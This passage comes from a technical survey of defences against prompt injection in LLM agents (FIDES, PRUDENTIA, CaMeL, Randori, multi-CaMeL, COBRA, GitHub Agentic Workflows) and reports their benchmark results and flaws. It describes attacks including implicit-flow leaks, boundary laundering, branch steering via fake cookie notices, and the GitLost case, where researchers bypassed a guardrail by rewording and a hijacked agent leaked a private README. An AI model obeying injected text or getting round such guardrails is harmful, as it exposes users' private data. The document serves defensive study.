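A rigged recommendation can still harm the user, but FIDES does not try to prevent it.

The test conditions also favoured FIDES. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly. A developer labelling a real application has no list of attacks to work from. The attacks also used fixed text, although this matters less for a check in code than for a classifier.

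The policy check alone was enough to produce the zero, since adding the same checks to the basic agent also stopped every genuine injection. The variables and the quarantined model are there to keep the agent useful once the checks are on. This table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed with no attack present:

| Workplace | Basic agent | Basic agent with checks | FIDES without checks | FIDES with checks |
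|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel agency | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Bank | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |

FIDES scored lower with its checks on than with them off, by 4.5 percentage points in the office suite, 9 in travel, 12.5 in banking and 16.2 in Slack. A developer deciding whether to adopt FIDES would compare it with the undefended basic agent, and it scored below that agent by 16, 29, 46.3 and 45.7 points, in the same order.

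Banking and Slack lose the most because more than 40% of their tasks depend on the content of tool results, compared with 5% in the office suite and 10% in travel. Many banking tasks, for instance, require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy should prevent. Other failures came from model errors, such as GPT-4o confusing variable names or fetching untrusted data it didn't need. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES with checks completed 64.5% of office tasks, 68% of travel tasks, 56.2% of banking tasks and 54.3% of Slack tasks.

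A few of the successes were lucky. In one banking task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The planning model flagged a transaction as suspicious because of its amount and changed the password without reading the untrusted description it should have checked.

Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of these experiments because they found it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. The results are therefore evidence for labels, variables and policy checks. They don't show how well the typed answers in the meeting-request example work, or how many of the lost banking and Slack tasks typed answers could recover.

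FIDES has performed worse under other policies. *APPA* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports attack success rates of 5.0% to 30.8% for two FIDES configurations on a different benchmark, AgentThreatBench. These figures apply only to the configurations tested, but they show that FIDES achieved its zero attack success rate on AgentDojo with a policy that suited that benchmark.

### Experiments on restricting data types

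Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, tested typed answers directly. They point out that FIDES suggests returning yes/no and multiple-choice values to the planning model but does not evaluate the idea. In their design, a quarantined agent may pass on whole numbers, decimals, yes/no values and choices from a list that the developer has vetted, but no free text. They built three agents this way:

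- For a shopping agent, the quarantined agent turns each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The shopping agent receives the median scores and the number of reviews.
- For a calendar agent, it turns an email thread into a list of one-hour slots that the other person has suggested.
- For a bug-fixing agent, it turns a bug report into a category, an estimate of the size of the fix, and a list of suspicious regions of code, given as file and line numbers. A planner writes three repair plans from this information, and a judge that has read the report returns only the number of the best plan.

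| Agent and model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, typed | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Typed answers don't reduce performance when a few scores or time slots contain everything the agent needs. A bug report is harder to reduce to numbers, and the bug-fixing agent lost 23.3 points even after Jacob and colleagues had put considerable effort into refining the format on separate tasks.

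Jacob and colleagues used one fixed hostile text for each agent, so the zeros mainly show that the software had no obvious hole. The stronger case for the design is their argument that a number or a vetted choice can't contain an instruction.

That argument is strong for short lists and weaker for large numbers. A 20-digit number can carry 66 bits, enough to encode a word or two, and the general design sets no upper limit on numbers. Even in the bug-fixing format, one suspicious region could carry up to 35 bits in a repository of 4,096 files with 1,024 lines each (12 for the file, 3 for its role and 10 for each of two line numbers). Still, the privileged agent treats those values as places in the code and seems unlikely to decode them into a command and obey it. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists to guard against this kind of encoding.

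*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) uses short free text instead. One agent reads the bug report and sends hints of at most 100 characters to a second agent, which can change the code but never reads the report. On 232 bug-fixing tasks with GPT-5.2, the pair completed 62.5%, compared with 61.2% for an undefended agent. When the first agent couldn't pass anything on, the second completed none of the tasks.

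Fixed attacks never succeeded against the hints, but an adaptive attack did. Hu and colleagues searched for short texts that might persuade the second agent, then planted an instruction in the bug report telling the reading agent to copy one. The reading agent always complied, and the attack succeeded in 4.7% of tasks. Longer hints raised both utility and the attack success rate. The comparison with the typed experiment is rough because the tasks were different. It suggests that free text recovers most of the utility that typed answers lose in bug fixing, but loses the guarantee that typed answers provide.

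### Why a well-formed answer can be false

Constrained decoding guarantees the form of an answer, but the quarantined model chooses the content after reading the attacker's text. In the masking example, a hostile email that can make the model favour "Ignore" can also make it favour `false`. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, states that an injection in a dual-model agent can't add a tool call but can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses the wrong answer.

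An attacker can sometimes succeed without an injection. A stranger who wants a fake meeting in the user's calendar can ask for one, and the quarantined model will correctly identify the message as a meeting request. Jacob and colleagues accept that their method does not prevent this kind of deception, which they regard as distinct from prompt injection. The distinction is fair as a definition, but deception can still harm the user, for example by leading the agent to buy the wrong product.

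Some designs reduce the problem. Because the shopping agent uses the median score, one dishonest review among nine has little effect, though someone who writes five of the nine controls the result. A schema can also include a failure value, so that the quarantined model doesn't have to choose `true` or `false` when the text doesn't contain the answer. *SPA* (2026), a later design, instructs its quarantined model to return such a value when the schema has one. Adding a third value raises the capacity of a yes/no answer from 1 bit to 1.58. It helps an uncompromised model that lacks information, but a hijacked model can still return a false answer.

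For actions that would do real damage if the answer were false, the remaining safeguard is to ask the user.

### PRUDENTIA and the number of approvals

PRUDENTIA is a 2026 extension of FIDES that tries to ask the user less often. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparison makes designs like FIDES look worse than they are. It sets an agent that gets no human help against an undefended agent, which in a security-critical setting would have to ask permission for every consequential action. They propose two measures of how much help an agent needs:

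- human-in-the-loop load, the total number of approvals needed across all the tasks that the agent completes;
- completion rate at k, the share of tasks that the agent completes with no more than k approvals each.

At k = 0 the agent works entirely alone.

FIDES doesn't show the planning model the policies, so the model may reveal a variable even when this will block its next step. PRUDENTIA includes the policy in each tool's description and gives the planning model the label of its context. Before revealing a variable, the model has to write a plan that explains why it needs the content and lists the calls that will follow.

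PRUDENTIA also lets the user endorse a piece of data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted, whereas in FIDES with an approval prompt the user approves single actions. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a to-do list of ten items, each of which needs a consequential call. If the planning model reads the email without endorsement, the user has to approve ten calls, but if the user endorses the email, the agent asks once and then carries out all ten. The planning model can skip endorsement when no consequential call will follow, for example when it only has to show the user a password-reset link.

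Kolluri and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo. The basic agent in this table asks before every consequential action:

| Model | Approvals, basic agent | Approvals, FIDES | Approvals, PRUDENTIA | Completed with none, FIDES | Completed with none, PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 48.2 | 18.8 | 16.4 | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 48.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 | 53.2% | 59.4% |
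| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |

PRUDENTIA's most impressive result is with GPT-5, where it completed 72.7% of tasks without asking for approval, about the same as the 72.3% that the basic agent completed with unlimited approvals. This largely answers the complaint that deterministic defences reduce utility too much, at least for strong models. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA needed more approvals than FIDES and completed fewer tasks without them, so the extra planning seems to help only models that can follow it.

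The approval counts leave out tasks that the agent failed, which makes unsuccessful agents look somewhat better than they are. Kolluri and colleagues exclude these tasks because in most failed runs the agent kept attempting blocked actions, and they expect that a person would notice and stop it. PRUDENTIA also costs more to run, averaging 3.9 to 6.3 US cents per task with GPT-4o, depending on the workplace, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES.

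On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, PRUDENTIA blocked every attack and needed no approvals. The user's tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post. Neither requires the agent to read hidden text, so WASP was an easy test of the design.

For all the AgentDojo figures, Kolluri and colleagues counted the points at which the agent would ask for approval, and assumed that a person would approve the harmless actions and stop any that came from an injection. They share Willison's worry that people will approve actions out of habit, and they leave the design of better prompts to future work. Showing people fewer prompts should make habitual approval less likely.

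Endorsement also makes each mistake more serious. Wrongly approving one call allows one bad action, but if a user endorses an email without noticing an instruction in white text, that instruction is marked as trusted, and the policy check on trusted actions will then pass any calls it leads to. Asking once instead of ten times is worthwhile only if the user reads the email carefully and sees everything the model will see.

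### FIDES in Microsoft's developer tools

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its software kit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it on an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A hostile report contains instructions to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file, but the agent's context then takes on the file's private label, and the policy blocks public comments from a private context.

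The released version depends heavily on developers to label their tools. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its results as trusted and public, so a single omission can let hostile text through without warning. Microsoft has asked users whether untrusted should be the default, which would be safer but would lead to more blocked actions and more prompts. Labels can also be lost inside tools. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PACE* that tracking works only if every step that transforms the data also carries its label, and agents regularly call tools whose inner workings the tracker can't follow.

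Microsoft has also added experimental labels to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, and to the server that connects agents to GitHub. That server labels content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. This rule is simple, but it also labels as trusted any outside text that an employee pastes into a private repository.

Microsoft still lists constrained decoding as a future direction. If an Agent Framework agent has to act on what an email says, it can instead reveal the text to the planning model and ask the user to approve any call the policy then blocks.

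## CaMeL re-tested: what tracking data does not catch

CaMeL tracks the source of every value much as FIDES does, but it settles the whole plan in advance. In FIDES the planning model chooses one tool call at a time. In CaMeL a privileged model writes a complete Python program from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. If a user asks the agent to send Bob a summary of Tuesday's notes, the program might be:

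```
notes = read_file("tuesday.txt")
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise these notes", notes)
send_email("bob@example.com", summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records that `summary` came from `notes`. Before running the last line, it checks a policy, for example that Bob may read everything the summary depends on. Hostile text in the notes can distort the summary, but it can't add a second email.

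### A secret revealed by a line that never runs

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that CaMeL's interpreter can lose track of a secret that a program uses in a condition. It handles the simple case. If a program emails an outsider only when the user's bank balance is above 10,000, the interpreter treats everything under that condition as secret and blocks the email. A roundabout version gets through:

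```
low = True
rich = True
if balance > 10000:
    low = False
if low:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("m@example.com", "yes")
```

| Line | Balance of 15,000 | Balance of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| `low = False` | Runs, so `low` is now false and secret | Skipped, so `low` stays true and public |
| `rich = False` | Skipped, so `rich` stays true and public | Runs, so `rich` is now false and public |
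| `send_email` | Runs, because `rich` is public | Skipped |

The outsider receives an email exactly when the balance is above 10,000. The interpreter marks a variable as secret only when it runs a line that changes the variable, and with the higher balance it never runs the line that changes `rich`. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s and call it an implicit flow, because the information travels through the choice of which lines run. The standard remedy is to stop the program when a secret condition is about to change something public, which here happens at `low = False`.

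A compiler can also prevent the leak by checking the code before it runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system in which the agent writes its programs in Scala. TACIT keeps secret data in a container, and the agent's code can process that data only with functions that have no access to files or the network. The result stays in the container, so a program can't test the balance and then send an email. TACIT lets hostile text influence the code the agent writes and relies on the compiler to reject harmful code.

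Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL marks an untrusted value as trusted when a program inserts it into a longer text. Programs routinely do this, so this flaw may matter more in practice than the contrived example above.

### A retry loop outside the tracker

An observer who knows that the program stopped can also infer that the balance was high. Most information-flow systems allow this leak of one bit per run. However, CaMeL runs its interpreter inside an ordinary Python loop that gets a new program from the privileged model when one fails. The interpreter doesn't track this loop, so each new attempt starts with clean labels even though it depends on the previous error.

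Anyone who controls the attempts can therefore ask a new yes/no question each time. For example, they can use a program that fails only when the balance is above a chosen figure. Halving the range each time would find any whole-dollar balance up to $131,071 in 17 attempts. CaMeL censors the error messages to reduce this risk, but Garby and colleagues point out that censoring gives no formal guarantee.

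An attacker can't use an email to write either of these programs, because the privileged model writes the first program before the agent reads any email. To exploit the gaps, an attacker would need a compromised privileged model, or one that happened to write unsafe code. The gaps are serious flaws because CaMeL's appeal is its guarantee, but none of the attacks in Garby and colleagues' own tests of CaMeL used them.

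### LLMbda, a verified alternative

Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Every value carries a label, as does the conversation with the model, and every step of a program passes labels on. A program can copy a conversation, use the copy to read untrusted text and then discard the copy, so a developer can build the dual-model pattern in ordinary code.

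They proved noninterference for every program in the language and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. Roughly, this means that if two runs differ only in their secrets, an observer of the public results can't tell the runs apart, except by whether they finish. The same holds for untrusted inputs and trusted results.

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the theorem compares probabilities. Let μ and ν give the probability of each public result in the two cases. Their totals can be less than 1, because a run may never finish. The theorem guarantees that there is a third distribution ω that is at least as large as both μ and ν for every result and has a total of at most 1. If both programs always finish, then μ = ν. Otherwise, half the sum of the differences |μ − ν| is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. If those are 2% and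 4%, half the sum is at most 3 percentage points.

The language has one deliberate exception, an instruction called `endorse` that marks untrusted data as trusted, as a user can in PRUDENTIA. A reviewer can find every use of it in the code. Using it weakens the protection against untrusted data, but the proof that secrets stay secret still holds.

Randori, an agent written in this language, replaces CaMeL's retry loop with a rehearsal in a simulated world, where no response comes from an attacker. The model tests and corrects its program there, and the agent then runs the finished program on the real tools. The model may use `endorse` in its program, but it must choose where to put it before the agent reads any outside text.

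### Results on the banking tasks

Garby and colleagues ran both agents on AgentDojo's banking workplace, which pairs 16 user tasks with 9 attacks, and repeated each run three times. Some of the CaMeL runs under attack did not finish, so the last column counts only completed ones:

| Agent and model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
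| CaMeL, checks off, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on, MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori, Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

Fewer than 1% of attacks on CaMeL succeeded without its policy checks. Adding the checks stopped every attack but cut CaMeL's utility by almost half. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that the program for the user's task would never contain, so fixing the program in advance is usually enough to stop the attack.

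Randori resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. The comparison is somewhat favourable to Randori, because it enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies. Randori can also waive a check with its `endorse` instruction. Without `endorse`, its utility fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. The test had only 16 tasks, so the margins of error on utility are around 20 percentage points either way. TypeGuard, a similar design in Haskell, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on, which adds to the evidence from this small test that CaMeL's checks reduce utility.

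### When the user asks the agent to obey a document

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori had endorsed the file, so the payment went through. Without `endorse`, the agent blocks the attack but also can't pay the genuine bill.

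Two of CaMeL's five failures came from a more open-ended task, which told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a loop that could call any tool the file named. This gave the file's author control of every tool and undid the separation between the two models.

No single case defeats all four of CaMeL, FIDES, TACIT and Randori, although Garby and colleagues argue that they all fail on the same few cases and that these mark the limit of information-flow defences. CaMeL's original evaluation had the same payment problem as Randori. In the case CaMeL shares with TACIT and FIDES, the agent quotes a hostile hotel review word for word. AgentDojo's text matching counts this as a successful attack, which is partly a fault in the scoring.

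The payment case looks like a real limit. The genuine bill and the false one come from the same file, and the user has told the agent to pay whatever bill it contains, so no rule about sources can separate them. Better records of who edited the file would reveal an intruder's changes, but not a dishonest bill from a supplier. A developer can reduce the damage by allowing payments only to payees the user already knows, or by having the user confirm the account number.

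### Several agents passing text to each other

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested whether a group of agents is secure if each one runs CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The coordinating agent got the data from a database agent, had a quarantined model summarise it, and passed a notification agent the sentence "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", followed by the summary.

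The attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator and the database agent handled it as untrusted data and followed their programs. But the notification agent treats whatever the coordinator sends as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that any such hierarchy with two or more agents and a tool that returns untrusted data is vulnerable to it, provided users can make certain ordinary requests.

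Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents in two:

```
notification_agent(
    message="Send the summary to Julie on Slack.",
    variables={"summary": summary})
```

The receiving agent's privileged model reads only `message`, and the interpreter rejects any `message` that depends on a tool's output. The values in `variables` keep their labels as they move.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. These are averages over five models, and most of the successes without CaMeL were against GPT-4.1, where 36.1% of attacks succeeded, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 24.6% did. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so the benchmark's attacks are too weak to show what CaMeL adds for a model like that.

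On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered utility by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because an agent had committed to its program before it could learn that the task needed another step. Sometimes a database agent couldn't find the requested dates and returned data for other dates, and the coordinator's program used that data without detecting the mismatch.

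Multi-CaMeL has no retry loop, so it avoids that leak. But it reuses CaMeL's interpreter and so inherits its implicit flows. An implicit flow could make `message` look independent of a tool's output when it actually depends on that output.

### Branch steering

Even when a program is fixed in advance, the data it reads can determine which of its branches runs. If a program contacts one agent when a web page says "approved" and another when it says "rejected", whoever writes the page chooses which agent is contacted. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) named this "branch steering" in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen.

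Such agents need programs with many branches, because the privileged model can't see the screen while it plans. Programs in this design, CaMeL-NOVA, have 39.7 branches on average, compared with 3.7 for ordinary AgentDojo tasks. Many of the CaMeL-NOVA programs include a routine step that looks for a cookie notice and clicks it. An attacker can put a fake notice in an advertisement, and the agent's own program then clicks through to the attacker's site. A policy on tools helps little, because the same `click` command might close a notice or confirm a payment.

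*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem. Attacks against CaMeL-NOVA succeeded in 87.8% of 74 cases, slightly below the 90.5% against an agent that doesn't separate planning from reading. This doesn't contradict multi-CaMeL's zero on AgentDojo, where attackers mostly want actions missing from the program, whereas these attackers want actions already in it. CaMeL-NOVA also ran without any policies on data.

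Zingrillo and colleagues' own defence, COBRA, has the privileged model set limits on each branch in advance, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may send. COBRA checks the web requests that clicks cause, not the clicks themselves. It stopped all 199 attacks in the full benchmark and kept 97% of the agent's utility. When they switched off the protection that each group of attacks targeted, 174 of the 199 succeeded. The same team wrote the benchmark and the defence, so the finding that no attack succeeded against COBRA needs an independent test.

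COBRA can't verify whether the condition for a branch is true, so an attacker can still choose between two outcomes the user has authorised. If the user's permission depends on a fact that only untrusted text can supply, COBRA is designed to ask the user before it finalises the plan.

### A formal comparison of defences

Branch steering can leak secrets as well as cause unwanted actions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* assesses whether 25 small example agents are secure, with proofs checked by the proof assistant Isabelle. It compares each agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if anything an attacker can learn through it would also be revealed by the reference agent on some input.

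One example models CaMeL's labels in an agent that answers an email. The agent is secure whatever the quarantined model does, but only because the policy blocks every reply, including the honest one. In another example, the program sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. The policy allows both numbers because they are public constants, but a hijacked quarantined model can base its answer on the user's private notes and so leak information about them. These examples follow CaMeL's normal mode. A strict mode also labels values with the conditions that control them, which should close this channel, but the analysis leaves the proof to future work.

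The most general positive result is for a simpler rule, under which the agent must, before acting on its first piece of untrusted text, permanently give up every tool that an injection could call. Any plan that follows this rule is secure, provided that each injection makes a single call and its timing doesn't depend on the secrets. An assistant that has to reply to the email it has just read can't work under this rule. The verdicts also cover only leaks, not other harms such as paying the wrong bill.

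## GitHub Agentic Workflows: read-only agents and checked outputs

An agent that answers bug reports has to read a stranger's text and then reply to it, so it can't give up its tools before it starts reading. GitHub Agentic Workflows handles such tasks by limiting the agent to reading and making proposals. Other code checks the proposals and carries them out once the agent has stopped.

GitHub is a site where developers store code in repositories and discuss it in issues, which are bug reports or requests. Anyone can open an issue in a public repository. Agentic Workflows runs on GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs when something happens in a repository. A developer writes a text file with settings at the top and plain English instructions below, and a coding agent such as Copilot, Claude or Codex follows the instructions.

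By default, all parts of a GitHub Actions job share one trust domain, so a hijacked agent could read access keys and contact any server. A hijacked triage bot started the compromise of Cline, a coding agent. GitHub's *Under the hood* assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, communicate through unintended channels and misuse permitted channels.

The file for an issue-triage workflow might look like this:

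```
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
network:
  allowed: [defaults]
tools:
  github:
    allowed-repos: current
    min-integrity: none
safe-outputs:
  add-labels:
    max: 2
  add-comment:
    max: 1
---
Label the new issue and ask for any missing details.
```

The workflow starts when someone opens an issue, and its agent may request up to two labels and one comment.

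### Checks when the workflow is compiled

A compiler first turns this file into an ordinary Actions file. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the compiler rejects invalid settings and expressions that contain secrets. It also ties each third-party component to an exact version of its code, so the workflow won't run malicious code that an attacker later publishes under the same version name. In strict mode, the compiler refuses to give the agent write permissions and forbids wildcards in the list of permitted sites.

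These policy checks on the configuration finish before any attacker's text arrives, so a hijacked agent can't loosen the limits on its own run. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) also requires a check before each run that nobody has altered the settings since compilation. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to tools.) Someone who can edit the original file can still remove the limits and recompile it, and GitHub relies on code review to prevent this.

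### Filtering text by its author

When someone opens an issue, one job checks whether that person's role allows them to start the workflow, and another cleans the text. The second job converts HTML tags to plain brackets, which exposes hidden comments, and removes both control characters and links to unapproved sites. An instruction in plain English still passes through unchanged, so the label GitHub's diagram gives the result, "Safe for AI consumption", is too strong.

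GitHub also filters content by its author's standing, which it calls integrity filtering. GitHub defines five levels:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Code changes that maintainers have accepted into the main branch, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | Content from the repository's owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| `unapproved` | Content from other contributors, including first-time ones |
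| `none` | Content from people with no history in the project |
| `blocked` | Content from users on a block list |

The developer sets a minimum level, and a gateway between the agent and GitHub removes anything below it from the results of the agent's tool calls. This is context isolation based on provenance labels, and an attacker can't get past it with clever wording. Even after a hijack, the agent can't fetch further text from below the minimum.

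The filter relies on trusted accounts posting trustworthy text. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, warns that comments from a maintainer's stolen account would still count as approved.

For triage, the filter can remove reports that the agent is supposed to sort. The default minimum for public repositories is `approved`, which hides strangers' issues. GitHub suggests `unapproved` for triage, but this still excludes people with no history in the project, and many bug reporters may well be in that group. The example uses `none` so that the agent can read every report. GitHub advises developers who choose `none` to review the agent's outputs before applying them, which removes much of the benefit of an automatic reply.

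A maintainer can also promote a single issue with a label or, if the developer has enabled it, a thumbs-up. This resembles endorsement in PRUDENTIA and has the same weakness, since the maintainer may overlook an instruction in the text.

GitHub applies the same levels to the data that workflows store between runs. Each level has its own cache, so a run that reads strangers' text can't leave instructions for a run that should read only trusted content.

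### The sandbox, the credentials and the firewall

The agent runs in a container with read-only access to GitHub. Coding agents need compilers and other programs from the host machine, so GitHub lets the agent read much of the host's file system but hides selected folders by covering them with empty ones. As long as the container software and the operating system have no exploitable flaws, a hijacked agent can run any code inside the container without gaining write access to the repository.

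GitHub keeps the most valuable credentials in containers separate from the agent's. An API proxy holds the language model's key and forwards the agent's requests to the model, while the gateway holds the keys for tools. GitHub says it aims to give the agent no secrets, but its specification allows the agent a read-only token.

A hijacked agent can't steal the key because it never receives it, but it can still use the service the key gives access to. GitHub warns that the proxy does not authenticate code already running in the agent's container, so an attacker's program there could presumably send its own requests to the model at the owner's expense.

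In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) attacked real workflows that lacked this separation, using temporary repositories. The workflows were built on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. The standard component for downloading a repository's code had saved the workflow's GitHub token, lightly encoded, in a settings file, and an injection could make an agent print the token. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. The researchers did not test GitHub's own system, where the agent's token could not be used to change code.

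Some workflows used to depend on personal access tokens, which stay valid for a long time and so are useful to anyone who steals them. In June, GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced that workflows could use the built-in Actions token instead.

The firewall lets the agent contact only the sites on a list. It is an out-of-band control, but it relies on no permitted site passing data on to an attacker. That condition did not hold for Microsoft 365 Copilot, where attackers used Teams and Bing as relays.

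A short allowlist can also stop legitimate work. In *feat* (2026), a change to the code of Agentic Workflows itself, the firewall blocked the package server for the Go programming language, which is probably why a test agent failed to build the project.

### How a proposal becomes a comment

The triage agent has no tool that posts a comment. It has a tool that records a request for one, which GitHub calls a safe output:

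```
{"type": "add_comment", "body": "Which version are you using?"}
```

The gateway checks that the request has the right format and adds it to a file. After the agent stops and a detection job has reviewed the file, a separate job, which has permission to write to issues, processes the requests. Before posting anything, it checks the format and number of requests, cleans the text, removes links to unapproved sites and checks which repository each request is for.

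Safe outputs combine structured output with policy checks. The table shows how the limits in the example would handle requests from a fully hijacked agent:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete the repository | The agent has no tool for requesting this |
| Post 50 comments | The job rejects all 50, because the limit is one |
| Comment on a different issue | The settings allow a comment only on the issue that started the run |
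| Open an issue in another repository | The settings don't include this type of request |
| Post a comment with a link to an unapproved site | The job removes the link and posts the rest |
| Post "Known bug. Turn off certificate checking until the next release." | The job posts the comment |

The last comment gives dangerous advice, but its type, number and destination are all permitted. As with typed answers in FIDES, the format limits what the attacker can do but doesn't ensure that the content is true. GitHub accepts this as a remaining risk in its specification and recommends monitoring and periodic review. An attacker could also link to malicious code in their own GitHub repository, because GitHub's domains are on the default list of approved sites. Readers may trust the comment more because it comes from the project's own bot.

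GitHub states that even a fully compromised agent can't "directly" modify a repository. However, GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that some configurations merge code changes automatically. In those configurations, a hijacked agent could get malicious code into the project if its request passed every check. The protection therefore depends on developers permitting few kinds of output and requiring human review for the dangerous ones.

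### The threat-detection job

Before the writing job starts, the detection job gives a second model the agent's requests, any code the agent has written and the workflow's instructions. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the model returns three yes/no values, for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, plus a list of reasons. By default, detection uses the same AI engine as the agent, but with a security prompt and no write permission.

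This is an in-band defence, because the detector reads text that the attacker may have shaped. A hijacked agent could write a comment that causes the detector to approve it, though the checks on type and number would still apply. The tool's documentation, *gh aw threat detection*, calls detection advisory and warns developers not to treat a "safe" result as a guarantee.

GitHub's accounts differ on what happens when the detector fails. In *Threat Detection*, the system stops the workflow and publishes nothing. In *gh aw threat detection*, the detector's final step uses a warning mode unless the developer has turned it off. In one example of this mode, from the discussion of *feat*, the detector produced no result, but the system still opened a pull request with a notice requiring manual review.

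Developers can add their own scanners, which also need testing. GitHub's sample code for adding LlamaGuard, a classifier that answers "safe" or "unsafe", accepts any answer that contains the string "safe". Since "unsafe" contains that string, the sample approves everything that LlamaGuard flags.

There seems to be no published measure of how many attacks GitHub's detection job catches or how many harmless outputs it blocks. Simulated tests of the whole system would also be hard to rely on. Isbarov and colleagues compared AgentDojo's simulation with real execution on 69 possible attack routes, 14 of which worked when executed. AgentDojo wrongly classed 10 of those 14 as failures and 8 of the other 55 as successes. They point out that AgentDojo was not designed to model this kind of infrastructure.

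### GitLost: a leak through a permitted comment

In July 2026 the security company Noma disclosed an attack that published private data in a comment that a workflow was permitted to post. The workflow described in Levi's *GitLost* ran whenever someone assigned an issue. It read the issue and replied with a comment, and it could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

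Noma's researchers wrote an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automated rule assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent then fetched a README file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment.

GitHub had guardrails against this, but the researchers got past them by trying variations and adding the word "Additionally". Levi reports that the word made the model reframe its output instead of refusing, which suggests that the guardrail was in-band. The agent requested one comment, which the workflow allowed, so the attack didn't need to defeat the separation between proposing and executing. A password scanner also wouldn't be expected to flag ordinary text from a README file.

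The workflow's owner had also given the agent unusually wide access. According to GitHub, the agent can by default read only its own repository and public ones, and needs an additional token to read other private repositories. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak to both an over-permissioned workflow and a guardrail that an attacker could bypass through wording.

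This is a fair description, but GitHub's defaults make the mistake easier. Once a developer adds a broader token, the agent can read every repository the token covers unless the developer also sets `allowed-repos`. The value `current` in the triage example would have prevented the leak. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes technology executive Vijendra Malhotra, who advises owners of such agents to treat their private repositories as "one well-crafted issue away from public".

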